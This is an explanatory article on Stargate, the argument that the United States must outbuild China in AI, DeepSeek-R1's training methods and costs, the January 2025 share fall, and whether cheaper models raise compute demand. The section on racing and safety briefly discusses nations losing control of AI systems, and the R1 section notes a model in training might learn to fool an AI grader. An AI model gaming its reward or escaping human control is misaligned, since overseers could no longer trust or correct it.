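# Stargate, DeepSeek and the argument that the United States must outbuild China in AI

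## How Stargate was presented as part of a race with China

Stargate is a company that builds AI data centres in the United States. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, founded it with the Japanese investment group SoftBank, the American software and cloud company Oracle, and MGX, an investment fund from the United Arab Emirates. President Donald Trump announced it at the White House on 21 January 2025, his first full day back in office. OpenAI and SoftBank wrote in the launch statement, *Announcing The Stargate Project* (2025), that the company intended to invest $500 billion over four years and would start on the first $100 billion immediately. SoftBank took responsibility for the finances and OpenAI for operations, and SoftBank's chief executive, Masayoshi Son, became chairman.

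Some of this was already under way. Oracle's chairman, Larry Ellison, told the White House audience that ten buildings of half a million square feet each were going up at the first site, in Abilene, Texas, and that there would eventually be twenty. Boak and Miller (2025), in *Trump holds first news conference, announcing major AI investment*, noted that the project went back to 2024, before Trump's election. Defense One's *Industry launches $100B AI-infrastructure effort to keep ahead of China* (2025) reports that the funding was disputed within a day. Elon Musk, who owns a rival AI company, wrote that SoftBank had "well under $10B secured", and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told him he was wrong.

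Supporters defended the spending on Stargate largely as a way to keep the United States ahead of China. But the Chinese company DeepSeek had released R1, a cheap and capable model, one day before the launch, which made that defence harder to sustain almost from the start.

### Why AI companies want so much compute

Compute is the processing power that companies use to train and run AI models. In training, a developer passes huge amounts of text and other data through a model and adjusts its internal numbers, the parameters, until its predictions improve. Training the largest models takes many thousands of specialised chips, called GPUs, working together for weeks or months. Running the finished model is called inference, and every question a customer asks adds to the compute used.

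*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) opposes racing but accepts that for at least a decade developers have steadily improved AI performance by using more data and computing power. OpenAI's *Infrastructure is Destiny* (2024) estimated that a single campus drawing five gigawatts of electricity would hold two million GPUs, cost $100 billion to build and earn $40 billion a year. At that price, Stargate's full budget would pay for five such campuses.

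### The race in OpenAI's policy papers

OpenAI published *Infrastructure is Destiny* in September 2024, and most of it is an economic pitch. The company calculated the economic effect of one campus in each of twelve states, with jobs created or supported during construction ranging from about 33,000 in New York to about 44,000 in Texas. The title draws on a historical analogy, since OpenAI attributes the United States' lead in AI to the fibre-optic and coaxial cable the country laid decades ago.

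OpenAI brought up China on the first page of its argument. It wrote that an estimated $175 billion in infrastructure funds was waiting for investors to commit it. The company said there was "no third option": if the money did not go into US-backed projects that spread the benefits of AI widely, it would go into China-backed projects that use AI to strengthen autocratic power.

The Economic Blueprint, a set of policy proposals, followed on 13 January 2025, a week before the inauguration. Announcing it, OpenAI (2025) named chips, data, energy and talent as the keys to AI and now explicitly described a race that "America can and must win". OpenAI again cited the $175 billion, this time warning that losing it would strengthen the Chinese Communist Party's influence around the world.

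The launch statement, published eight days later, was much milder and did not contain the words "China" or "race". In it, OpenAI and SoftBank promised to "secure American leadership in AI" and to provide "a strategic capability to protect the national security of America and its allies".

At the White House, Trump (2025), in *Remarks on Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure Development and an Exchange With Reporters*, said that he wanted to keep the technology in the country and that "China is a competitor, and others are competitors". He also said that the investment would normally have gone to other countries, "in particular, China", but by then he was counting an earlier SoftBank pledge and $20 billion from the Emirati developer DAMAC as well as Stargate. The three executives talked about other subjects. Ellison discussed health records and cancer vaccines, Son discussed a golden age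 and the arrival of superintelligence, and Altman discussed jobs and his pleasure at building in the United States.

Ylli Bajraktari, who runs the Special Competitive Studies Project, a Washington think tank, told Defense One that the biggest American bottleneck was infrastructure and that China was good at building it quickly. Greg Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies thought the contest with China was moving from software secrets toward hardware on a massive scale.

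### Testing the premises

Put together from OpenAI's papers, the race argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Leadership in AI depends on infrastructure: data centres, chips and power.
2. Investors will put their capital into either US-backed or China-backed projects.
3. The country that leads will shape how the world uses AI.
4. So the United States must build now.

The link between compute and performance supports the first premise, but it is harder to show that infrastructure determines who leads. Colin Kahl, a former Pentagon official, estimated in *The Myth of the AI Race* (2026) that US firms control roughly 70 percent of the world's AI compute and Chinese firms around 10 percent. That advantage lets American companies train larger models and serve more customers. Yet Kahl also judged the best Chinese models to be only marginally behind for much everyday work, such as summarising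 documents or writing routine code.

Before Stargate existed, OpenAI included a page on China's progress in its 2024 paper. OpenAI listed five Chinese models or model families at the level of GPT-4o, then one of its own best models, and added that DeepSeek-Coder-V2 outperformed GPT-4 Turbo on evaluations. It also ranked China second in the world in compute. OpenAI meant the list as a warning to build faster, but a reader could as easily have taken it as evidence that a country with less compute was keeping up.

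The second premise depends on the $175 billion figure, which does not support it. According to a footnote in the 2024 paper, OpenAI used industry reports to add up money in infrastructure funds, filtering for energy, renewable energy, telecommunications and utilities. Those sectors can include data centres, but also wind farms, gas pipelines and mobile networks. The paper's main text correctly described the money as "global infrastructure funds". In January 2025, OpenAI instead described it as money "sitting in global funds awaiting investment in AI projects". The full Blueprint, which OpenAI's *AI in America* (2025) reproduces in a February update, makes the same claim and links to the 2024 paper, so the new wording was not based on a new estimate. OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, went further in an interview for Axios' *OpenAI's new "blueprint"*, calling the money "dry powder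 for AI infrastructure", investors' slang for money that a fund has raised but not yet spent.

The footnote makes the claim that there is no third option look plainly wrong. A fund that passes over a data centre in Texas can buy a power grid in Spain. OpenAI offered no evidence in either paper that these funds were considering Chinese projects. The $175 billion is also less than a tenth of the spending already forecast for data centres. Boak and Miller cite an October 2024 forecast by the investment company Blackstone of $1 trillion in the United States over five years and another $1 trillion abroad.

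A weaker version of the premise is easier to defend. Slow permits or a shortage of power can lead developers to build in another country. OpenAI complained to the Commerce Department in autumn 2024 that planning and permitting could be "lengthy and complex". That is a reason to speed up permits regardless of any race with China.

If the contest is over where the world's capital goes, then foreign investment in Texas is a success, which helps explain why a project about American leadership has Japanese and Emirati money in it. In the Blueprint, OpenAI proposed a compact among "US allies and partner nations" to ease access to capital and supply chains, with common security standards. Stargate is American in where it builds and who operates it, but two of its four initial equity funders are foreign, and one of those two carries the financial responsibility. Investors in Tokyo and Abu Dhabi have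 their own reasons for putting money into AI, and the launch statement doesn't explain what happens if those reasons diverge from Washington's.

People who talk about winning the race mean at least two different things. Some mean being first to artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches the most competent humans in every kind of mental work. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) describe this view in *Against racing to AGI* before arguing against it. In their account, supporters believe that AGI is feasible soon and that sole control of it would give a country a "decisive strategic advantage", the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for a lead big enough to allow world domination. Supporters also believe that a nation's security depends on who gets that advantage, and that some rival is racing for it or soon will be.

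Others define winning as leading the world market. David Sacks, while he was Trump's AI adviser, said that winning meant a world running on American technology, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, a May 2026 history of the idea. OpenAI's papers mostly describe this goal, while Son and Altman both spoke of AGI at the Stargate launch.

The difference matters for a $500 billion decision because a prize that one country can win once and keep for ever would justify almost any speed, whereas a country that falls behind in market share one year can catch up the next. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum observe that nobody runs a GDP race, because there is no finish line. Kahl sees several simultaneous contests, over models, computing infrastructure, technical standards, and the use of AI in robots and factories, and thinks it plausible that each country will lead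 in some of them.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum present the reasoning that follows, if one accepts the strong version of the prize, as a prisoner's dilemma, in which two parties each do what is best for themselves and both end up worse off. Two countries choose whether to race, and only the order of their payoffs matters, not the exact numbers. If neither races, each gets 3. If both race, each gets 2. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Racing gives a higher payoff whatever the rival chooses (4 instead of 3, or 2 instead of 0), so both race and get 2 instead of the 3 they would each get if neither raced.

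The two philosophers make two objections to this table. First, its payoffs for racing are too high if racing brings a serious chance of catastrophe for everyone, including the winner. Second, it treats the rival's choice as fixed, when one country's decision to race may cause the other to race too. They concede that racing might make sense against an opponent who is certain to race, so whether the United States should race depends a good deal on what China is doing.

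### Is China running the same race?

Transformer made the case that China is not racing to build AGI. China's AI+ Initiative, its main national plan for the technology, does not mention AGI and concentrates on spreading AI through existing industries. The Five-Year Plan of March 2026 refers only to exploring "development paths" toward general AI. Beijing has made no concerted move to pool the country's compute, which a state programme to build AGI would need. As counterevidence, the same article reports that the heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu AI and Alibaba have all said they are pursuing AGI. But their budgets are far smaller than those of their American rivals. Zhipu had raised about $2 billion in total, while Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI.

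Rendall and colleagues similarly write that China is not obviously talking or behaving as if it wants to reach superintelligence first, "at any rate in public". That qualification is needed because published plans are weak evidence about secret ones, and a government can change its plans faster than a rival can build a power station.

Mitch Jones of the campaign group Food & Water Watch draws a much bolder conclusion in Naked Capitalism's *The AI Race With China Is a Lie Told by Big Tech* (2026). He argues that Chinese developers care about robots and AI inside products, so the two countries have different goals and the United States doesn't need giant data centres to beat anyone. But Jones also grants that China develops language models almost as quickly as American companies do, even though AGI isn't its main focus. This rather weakens his case, because people worried about China's capabilities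 are unlikely to worry much less if those capabilities are a by-product of other goals.

According to a passage quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), the real race is between AI companies, most of them American, rather than with China. Stargate fits this description fairly well, since OpenAI was to be the main user of the data centres and the companies it would most directly outbuild include Google and Anthropic.

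### Whose interest the argument serves

OpenAI has long made some form of this case. In 2017, according to a New Yorker report that Transformer retells, Altman told US intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in government funding to keep up. One official later concluded that it was a sales pitch. In the Blueprint, OpenAI also asked for protection from differing state laws, and for federal purchase commitments and credit support for infrastructure, arguing that private markets might not pay for enough of it.

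*Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) treats Stargate as an example of a giant industrial project that its backers justify by the need to stay competitive. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues that talk of an arms race has led the United States to sacrifice regulation at home. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz launched a political fund, Leading the Future, that raised over $100 million. Fortune's *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big* (2026) reports that people regard Lehane as a force behind the fund.

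None of this makes the argument false, and people with nothing to sell believed it too. In January 2025, Joe Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, predicted "catastrophe" if the United States lost its lead. Transformer, whose main funder also finances work on catastrophic risks, acknowledges that some advocates are sincere. But these interests are a reason to check the numbers, as the $175 billion figure shows. The race is also used to justify opposing policies. Anthropic's chief executive cites it in calling for tighter limits on chip sales to China, while Nvidia, which makes the chips, uses it to argue for looser ones.

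### Racing and safety

Rendall and colleagues name three dangers in a race to superintelligence: the United States could lose, the race could provoke a war, or both countries could lose control of the systems they were building. A war could start, for example, if one nuclear power came to fear that the other was about to gain a permanent advantage. They argue that a race could lead to loss of control because safe AI takes longer to develop than unsafe AI. A race takes time, money and staff away from research on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend. It also encourages secrecy and makes it harder for the two countries to work together.

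In the best-known reply, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that a "healthy lead" makes a country safer because the country can use part of it to slow down and get alignment right. A second reply, which Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum present fairly, is that alignment researchers need powerful models to study, so slowing the industry would also slow their work.

Rendall and colleagues reply to Aschenbrenner that his plan works only if China lets the United States pull ahead without attacking and then accepts American terms, or if the United States can disarm China without unacceptable losses. The plan also needs a US government that wants to use its lead to improve safety. The early signs of that were poor, as Trump revoked Biden's 2023 order on AI safety standards the day before he announced Stargate. Still, building a data centre does not in itself mean cutting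 corners on safety, because the same chips can run safety tests or train the next model, and the owner or a regulator decides which.

OpenAI's position has since changed. In May 2026, hours before Trump met Xi Jinping, Lehane said that the company would support a global AI governance body with China as a member, as Bloomberg's *OpenAI Floats Idea of Global AI Governance Body With US, China* (2026) reported. He still wanted the United States to lead the body and to use its advantage in AI to get it established. In July more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to help build the tools for pacing AI development, according to Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026). Altman said the same week that he had discussed the need to slow down. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*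 (2026) described the obstacle as the fact that no company was in a position to slow down alone.

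## DeepSeek-R1 and the fall in technology shares, January 2025

DeepSeek began as an offshoot of High-Flyer, a Chinese hedge fund that used AI in its trading. *DeepSeek Debates*, by Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) at the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, reports that High-Flyer split the company off in May 2023 and funded it with its own money because outside investors saw no business model in it. The paper puts DeepSeek's staff at about 150.

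In December 2024 DeepSeek released V3, a general-purpose language model, with a technical report that gave its training cost. It released R1, which uses the same base model, on 20 January 2025, and Trump announced Stargate the next day. American technology shares fell on Monday 27 January, about a month after DeepSeek published the cost figure that alarmed investors.

### R1 against OpenAI's o1

R1 is a reasoning model, meaning it works through intermediate steps before it answers. OpenAI had announced the first well-known model of this kind, o1, only in September 2024. R1 is also open-weight, so anyone with suitable hardware can download its parameters and run it. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) compares R1 with o1 on standard tests. The scores are percentages.

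| Test | R1 | o1 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 79.8 | 79.2 |
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 97.3 | 96.4 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming problems) | 65.9 | 63.4 |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairs to real software) | 49.2 | 48.9 |
| Aider-Polyglot (code editing) | 53.3 | 61.7 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 71.5 | 75.7 |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 30.1 | 47.0 |

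R1 roughly matched o1 in mathematics and programming contests but answered far fewer factual questions correctly. Small differences between their scores mean little, because DeepSeek had trouble accessing o1 from mainland China and took o1's scores from OpenAI's reports. Patel and colleagues complained that DeepSeek didn't mention tests on which R1 was behind, though the updated paper includes several. They made a better point about timing, since OpenAI had already shown results from a stronger successor, o3, and Google had released a cheaper reasoning model a month before R1.

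The difference in price was much larger. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (Taboga, 2026) lists R1 at $2.19 per million output tokens (a token is a word or part of one) and o1-preview, the early version of o1, at $60, about 27 times as much.

DeepSeek's low price doesn't prove that its costs were equally low. Patel and colleagues thought that DeepSeek was selling at cost to win customers. SemiAnalysis later described another way to keep the price down. Processing many users' requests together on the same chips lowers the cost of each token but makes everyone wait longer. Still, DeepSeek could not have kept R1 expensive for long because, as Taboga points out, other companies could rent chips and serve the same open weights.

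### What made the models cheap

Most of the savings came from V3, which DeepSeek described in the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). V3 has 671 billion parameters, but because it is a mixture of experts, it uses only 37 billion of them, about 5.5 percent, on each token. In most layers, a small router scores many subnetworks, called experts, and sends each token to the eight with the highest scores. The layer then adds their outputs, weighted by score, to the output of a shared expert that processes every token. The unused experts add almost no computation, but the chips still need enough memory to hold every expert.

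Routers tend to send too much work to a few experts, which leaves some chips overloaded and others idle. The usual remedy is to penalise imbalance during training, but a heavy penalty makes the model worse. DeepSeek instead added an adjustable number to the score the router uses to choose each expert. After each training step, the system lowers this number for overloaded experts and raises it for underused ones. The number affects which experts are chosen but not how much their outputs count.

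V3's mixture-of-experts architecture built on earlier work. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) traces the idea through Google's GShard in 2020 and the Mixtral model of January 2024. DeepSeek has kept the design since, including in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026).

V3 also saves memory. While a language model writes, it keeps a record of every earlier token so that it doesn't have to process the whole text again for each new token. The record grows with the conversation and limits how many users one chip can serve. V3 compresses each token's record into a much shorter list of numbers and rebuilds what it needs from that. Patel and colleagues put the reduction at about 93 percent compared with standard attention, the mechanism that uses these records. The compression mainly makes inference cheaper, so it helps explain R1's price more than V3's training cost.

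DeepSeek also did most of V3's arithmetic with 8-bit numbers instead of the usual 16-bit ones, which in theory doubles the speed. Numbers this short cover only a narrow range, and a single very large value can make every other number scaled with it imprecise. DeepSeek therefore scaled the numbers in small groups and kept the running totals at higher precision. In tests on two smaller models, each trained on about a trillion tokens, prediction error stayed within 0.25 percent of that of 16-bit versions. According to Patel and colleagues, leading American laboratories were already training with 8-bit numbers, though, unlike DeepSeek, they hadn't published the details.

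DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s, chips that Nvidia made for China with reduced chip-to-chip bandwidth to comply with the 2022 US export rules. Mixture-of-experts models like V3 send a lot of data between chips, and on this hardware V3 would have spent about as much time on communication as on calculation. To avoid this, DeepSeek's engineers had the chips calculate while data was in transit and sent each token to at most four of the cluster's eight-chip machines.

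### How DeepSeek taught R1 to reason

DeepSeek turned the V3 base model into a reasoning model using reinforcement learning, in which a model makes attempts and the training strengthens whatever earns a reward. In *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, the *Nature* version of the R1 paper, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) describe how they first trained an experimental model, R1-Zero, using only this method. They chose problems whose answers a computer can check, such as a mathematics problem with one correct result or a program that has to pass a set of tests. This meant they didn't need people to write out worked solutions, or a second AI model as the grader, which the model in training might have learned to fool.

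R1-Zero made 16 attempts at each question, and the training method compared them with one another:

advantage of an attempt = (its reward − the group's average reward) ÷ the group's standard deviation

Suppose four of the 16 attempts are right and earn 1 each, while the other twelve earn 0 (leaving aside a second reward for using the correct format). The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each right attempt has an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training then makes the right attempts more likely and the wrong ones less likely. If all 16 are right or all 16 are wrong, the model learns nothing from the comparison. The older standard method uses a second network, often as large as the model itself, to predict the reward an attempt will earn. DeepSeek's method saves memory and computation by doing without that network.

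R1-Zero's score on AIME rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent during training. Its answers grew longer because longer reasoning earned more rewards, but they were hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. For R1, DeepSeek started with a few thousand examples of readable reasoning, applied reinforcement learning, and then trained the model on about 800,000 further examples. A last round of reinforcement learning also rewarded helpful and harmless answers.

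The method works best where a computer can check the answer. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that they had no equally reliable reward for tasks such as writing, and that tests on large software projects took too long for them to use the method extensively there.

### Where the $5.6 million comes from

DeepSeek counted the hours that its H800s spent on training and multiplied them by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour.

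| Stage | H800 hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| V3, main training run | 2,664,000 | $5,328,000 |
| V3, extension to longer texts | 119,000 | $238,000 |
| V3, final tuning | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| **V3 total** | **2,788,000** | **$5,576,000** |
| R1-Zero | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| Creating example data for R1 | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1 | 41,000 | $82,000 |
| **R1 total** | **147,000** | **$294,000** |

The two totals add up to $5.87 million. Investors had only the first in January 2025. DeepSeek published the R1 figure with the *Nature* paper that September, as Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* reported.

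The number of hours is believable. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per active parameter per token, so V3, with 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion tokens, would have needed about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI training, used a similar figure and calculated that the cluster would have had to run at about 23 percent of its theoretical peak for 55 days. Some people doubted the figure because V3 performed so well for so little compute. Meta's Llama 3 70B, for example, used about twice as much compute and performed considerably worse. Epoch AI attributed the difference to V3's better algorithms, since the Llama model lacked many of its innovations.

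But the $5.576 million is a notional rent for the chips used in one successful training run, not the total DeepSeek spent to develop V3. DeepSeek stated in the same report that the figure excludes earlier research and smaller experiments on architectures, algorithms and data. It also excludes failed runs, salaries and the purchase of the chips. Patel and colleagues noted that the compressed attention memory alone took a team several months to develop. They compared treating the $6 million as the cost of the model to treating one item on a bill of materials as the price of the whole product.

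They estimate that DeepSeek's servers cost about $1.6 billion to buy, including more than $500 million for chips, and another $944 million to operate. The estimate depends on how many chips DeepSeek had, which is disputed, and DeepSeek shared its chips with High-Flyer. Even a quarter of the $1.6 billion would be about 70 times the published figure for V3.

### Comparing one training run with another

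A fair comparison sets V3's $5.6 million against the computing cost of another single training run. Taboga cites estimates from Stanford University's AI Index of $79 million for OpenAI's GPT-4, $170 million for Meta's Llama 3.1-405B and $192 million for Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra. By these estimates, V3's run cost about a fourteenth as much as GPT-4's and a thirtieth as much as Llama's.

Some of the difference in cost between GPT-4 and V3 reflects the passage of time. Patel and colleagues cite estimates that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls fourfold each year. GPT-4 came out 21 months before V3, and the trend alone would have cut its cost to about $7 million by the time V3 appeared. V3 was the better model and cost a little less than that, so DeepSeek was ahead of the trend, but by less than a factor of fourteen. Meta released Llama 3.1-405B only five months before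 V3, so the trend explains very little of the thirtyfold gap between them. Patel and colleagues put the training cost of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which V3 roughly matched, in the tens of millions of dollars. DeepSeek's advantage on a single training run therefore ranged from several-fold to thirtyfold, depending on the model used for comparison.

These numbers are not comparable to Stargate's $500 billion, so the ratio of about 90,000 between Stargate's budget and V3's figure is meaningless. Stargate's budget was to pay for data centres over four years, and their owners could use the chips inside for years of research, many training runs and answering customers' requests. V3's figure covers less than two months' use of 2,048 chips and does not include serving customers. OpenAI estimated in 2024 that a single $100 billion campus would hold two million chips, nearly a thousand times as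 many as DeepSeek used for V3.

It is less misleading to compare the two projects' capital spending. Stargate's planned $500 billion is about 300 times the $1.6 billion that Patel and colleagues estimated for DeepSeek's servers. The comparison is still loose, because the first figure is a plan and the second is an estimate of past purchases. But the gap is large enough to make people ask what the extra money would buy, and critics of Stargate did not need the $5.6 million figure to raise that question.

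### The market fall of 27 January

Nvidia's shares fell by 17 percent on 27 January. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia loses $589 billion in market cap* reports that this was the largest one-day loss of market value for any company in history. Other outlets put the loss at slightly different amounts, such as $593 billion in Daily Sabah's *Global selloff sheds $600B off Nvidia's value as DeepSeek jolts AI sector* (2025).

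Shares in two of Stargate's founding companies also fell, Oracle's by more than 10 percent and SoftBank's in Tokyo. Oracle's Larry Ellison lost $22.6 billion, according to Fortune (2025), more than Nvidia's Jensen Huang. Some of that was a recent gain, since Ellison's fortune had jumped the week before on the news of Stargate, as the Milwaukee Independent noted. Oracle's shares rose 3.4 percent and Nvidia's nearly 6 percent in early trading in Frankfurt on Tuesday.

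According to Taboga, an economist at the Bank of Italy who drew on market commentary, investors reasoned that if a company could train and run a model this good so cheaply, forecasts of demand for AI chips were too high. Taboga measured the change in share prices from the close of trading on Friday 24 January to the close on Monday 27 January. Over that period, a world index of semiconductor shares fell by 12.0 percent, the Nasdaq 100 by 3.0 percent and the S&P 500 by 1.5 percent.

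The window opens four days after R1's release because prices barely reacted at first. Taboga attributes the delay to the time it took for outside analyses and data on R1's popularity to circulate. This explanation is plausible, but starting the window later makes the cause harder to establish. A window chosen because commentators have already identified it as the moment when prices moved will contain a large movement whatever caused it.

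Taboga presents the falls as raw price changes, not as the effect of R1. They are not adjusted for what the shares would have done without it. Companies were also reporting quarterly earnings at the time, which could have pushed prices either way. He therefore writes that the falls are not even an upper limit on R1's effect, because unrelated good news may have offset part of it.

The best evidence that DeepSeek was behind the fall is that companies that sell AI chips fell much further than companies that buy them. Amazon and Meta, both large buyers, rose by 0.2 and 1.9 percent over the same window. They stood to gain if AI became cheaper to run, whereas a general loss of confidence in technology companies would probably have pulled them down too. The pattern isn't perfect, since Microsoft and Alphabet, also large buyers, fell by 2.1 and 4.2 percent.

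## Whether cheaper models reduce the need for compute: the 2025 debate and the record since

Investors who sold Nvidia shares on 27 January 2025 thought American companies planned to buy far more chips than they would need. Kahn (2025), in *DeepSeek caused a $600 billion freakout*, compared the roughly 2,000 chips used to train DeepSeek's V3 with the 100,000 better chips in Colossus, a cluster that Elon Musk's xAI had built in Tennessee. Stargate's founders were planning something much bigger.

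The sceptics argued that the world would need much less compute than Stargate's founders expected, leaving some of the data centres idle. They also made a separate argument that the data centres might be busy and still lose money. OpenAI's customers have to cover the cost of its research and failed experiments, while a company that rents chips and runs R1 only has to cover the chips and the power. If customers find the two services equally good, the price will fall towards the cheaper company's costs, and OpenAI will have little left to repay investors. Constellation Research's *Stargate ramps as OpenAI, Oracle, Softbank outline 5 new data centers* cites an estimate by the consultancy Bain that AI companies will need $2 trillion in annual revenue by 2030 to fund the computing power that customers are expected to want.

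### Why cheaper AI can use more chips

The best-known reply to the first claim is the Jevons paradox. William Stanley Jevons, a nineteenth-century British economist, noticed that when technology made a resource more efficient to use, people tended to use more of it in total. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, cited the paradox on the day of the share fall. Pat Gelsinger, the former head of Intel, made the same argument, writing, "The markets are getting it wrong." Kahn explained how it might work for AI. High running costs had made it hard for businesses to earn a return on reasoning models, but at R1's prices they could afford to use them for many more tasks.

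Whether total compute use rises depends on how strongly demand responds to price. Economists measure this with the price elasticity, *e*, which is roughly the percentage by which purchases rise when the price falls by 1 percent. Suppose better methods cut the compute needed for each answer by a factor of *g*, and sellers pass the whole saving on. Customers then buy *g*^*e* times as many answers, and each answer needs 1/*g* as much compute as before:

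change in compute use = *g*^*e* × 1/*g* = *g*^(*e* − 1)

With a tenfold gain in efficiency, compute use falls to 0.32 times its old level if the elasticity *e* is 0.5, stays the same if *e* is 1, and rises to 3.2 times if *e* is 1.5. Nadella's argument therefore holds only if the elasticity is above 1, and Kahn reports no estimate of it from Nadella or Gelsinger. The elasticity can change over time, since companies that already use AI for everything they want will not buy much more when the price falls again.

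The formula also implies that the sceptics' two claims are in tension. If sellers kept the whole saving as profit, prices would not change and compute use would fall by the full factor of *g*. Competition from open-weight models forces sellers to pass the saving on to customers, which reduces OpenAI's margins but makes total compute use more likely to rise.

Reasoning models complicate the calculation because they give better answers when they use more compute. If each token takes a tenth as much compute but a model writes ten times as many tokens to solve a problem, the problem takes as much compute as before.

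Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argued in a January 2025 essay on DeepSeek that when training becomes more efficient, companies generally use the gain to train a better model, because a more intelligent system is worth so much to them. A method that lets DeepSeek do more with 2,000 chips also lets a richer company do more with 100,000. Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, similarly said on a podcast that everyone would prefer more compute for training, experiments and trying a problem many times. But companies must also be able to pay for that compute, and Amodei's argument holds only as long as customers or investors value the better model at more than it costs.

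### OpenAI's submission to the White House

On 13 March 2025, Lehane (2025) sent the White House OpenAI's proposals for a national AI plan. He wrote that a model's intelligence "roughly equals the log of the resources" used to train and run it. Under that relationship, each tenfold increase in resources adds the same amount of intelligence, so going from $50 billion to $500 billion would bring the same improvement as going from $5 billion to $50 billion.

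OpenAI justified the rising cost by saying it believed the social and economic value of each further step in intelligence was "super-exponential", meaning that value would eventually grow faster than the cost of the next step. If each tenfold increase in spending only doubled the value, the later increases would lose money. The case for spending $500 billion on Stargate therefore depends heavily on this belief, which is much harder to test than the link between compute and performance.

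Lehane also wrote that the cost of using a given level of AI falls about tenfold every twelve months and that lower prices lead to much more use. This is the Jevons argument again, but such a fast decline is a problem for anyone who has to pay off a data centre over many years. At that rate, a service that sells for $100 today will sell for about $10 in a year, so the company will have to sell ten times as much of it, or offer something better, to keep its revenue steady.

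Lehane thought that R1 was "at best on par with several US models" but that it showed the American lead was "not wide and is narrowing". He used the rivalry with China to repeat OpenAI's request for relief from state AI laws. He counted 781 AI-related bills before state legislatures that year, and proposed that companies that voluntarily cooperated with the federal government should be exempt from state rules on the security of the most advanced models. His reason was that states can enforce such rules more easily against American companies than against Chinese ones. That is true of most domestic regulation, and R1 was poor evidence that state laws were holding American companies back, because DeepSeek had caught up mainly through better engineering.

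### Chip sales and usage since R1

Demand for chips did not fall. According to Taboga, Nvidia took in $82 billion in the three months to April 2026, up 86 percent from $44 billion a year earlier. Investors who sold the shares expecting Nvidia's sales to shrink were wrong, at least over that period.

Taboga also estimated usage from the records of OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes customers' requests to many AI models. The table's figures for the four US laboratories (Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI) cover only their closed models, whose parameters they don't publish.

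| Week beginning | All models (trillion tokens) | Top four US laboratories (trillion tokens) | Their share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 January 2025 | 0.53 | 0.34 | 64% |
| 19 January 2026 | 7.49 | 4.61 | 62% |
| 20 July 2026 | 58.00 | 13.19 | 23% |

Total traffic on OpenRouter grew about 109-fold in eighteen months, while the four laboratories' traffic grew 39-fold and their share fell sharply. Almost all of that fall came in 2026. Their share hardly changed in the year after R1's release, so R1 by itself did not draw many customers away from them.

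Taboga calls the growth in chip demand the "Jevons paradox in practice". The data fit that description, but they cannot prove that cheap models caused the growth. Models also became much more capable over those eighteen months, and companies began to use them as agents, which use many tokens to carry out long tasks. Some of the chip spending, including Stargate's, was planned before R1 came out.

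Any rough estimate of the elasticity depends heavily on how much of OpenRouter's 109-fold growth came from lower prices. If prices fell at OpenAI's rate of tenfold a year, they fell about 32-fold in eighteen months. If that fall alone produced the growth, the elasticity was about 1.4, well above the threshold of 1. But if better models, new products and OpenRouter's own popularity would have multiplied traffic by 3.5 at constant prices, which is quite plausible, the elasticity was only about 1, and greater efficiency left compute use roughly where it would have been anyway. Tokens are also an imperfect measure of compute, because a small model uses far less compute per token than a large one.

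The evidence on profits is less favourable to Stargate's founders. Nvidia's revenue comes from what data-centre owners spend, so a rise in it does not show whether they will earn the money back. Some customers have switched to cheaper models. Taboga mentions Lindy, a start-up that reportedly moved all its traffic from Anthropic's Claude to DeepSeek to save several million dollars, and a developer who estimated that an hour of AI-assisted programming cost about $10 on a leading US model and less than 50 cents on DeepSeek.

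However, a laboratory's share of tokens can differ from its share of revenue. A study that Taboga cites found that customers on OpenRouter paid an average of $1.86 per million tokens for closed models and $0.23 for open ones in mid-2025. If those prices had still applied in July 2026, the four laboratories' 23 percent of tokens would have brought in about 70 percent of the revenue. OpenRouter also attracts customers who find it easy to switch. ChatGPT subscribers and companies that have built their software around one supplier have more reasons to stay, such as saved history, existing contracts and the supplier's guarantees about their data.

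### Kimi K3 and the price of a frontier model

On 16 July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, an open-weight model with 2.8 trillion parameters, about four times as many as R1. It ranked third on a widely used index of model ability, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Moonshot charged $15 per million output tokens, nearly seven times R1's original price and half the price of GPT-5.6 Sol.

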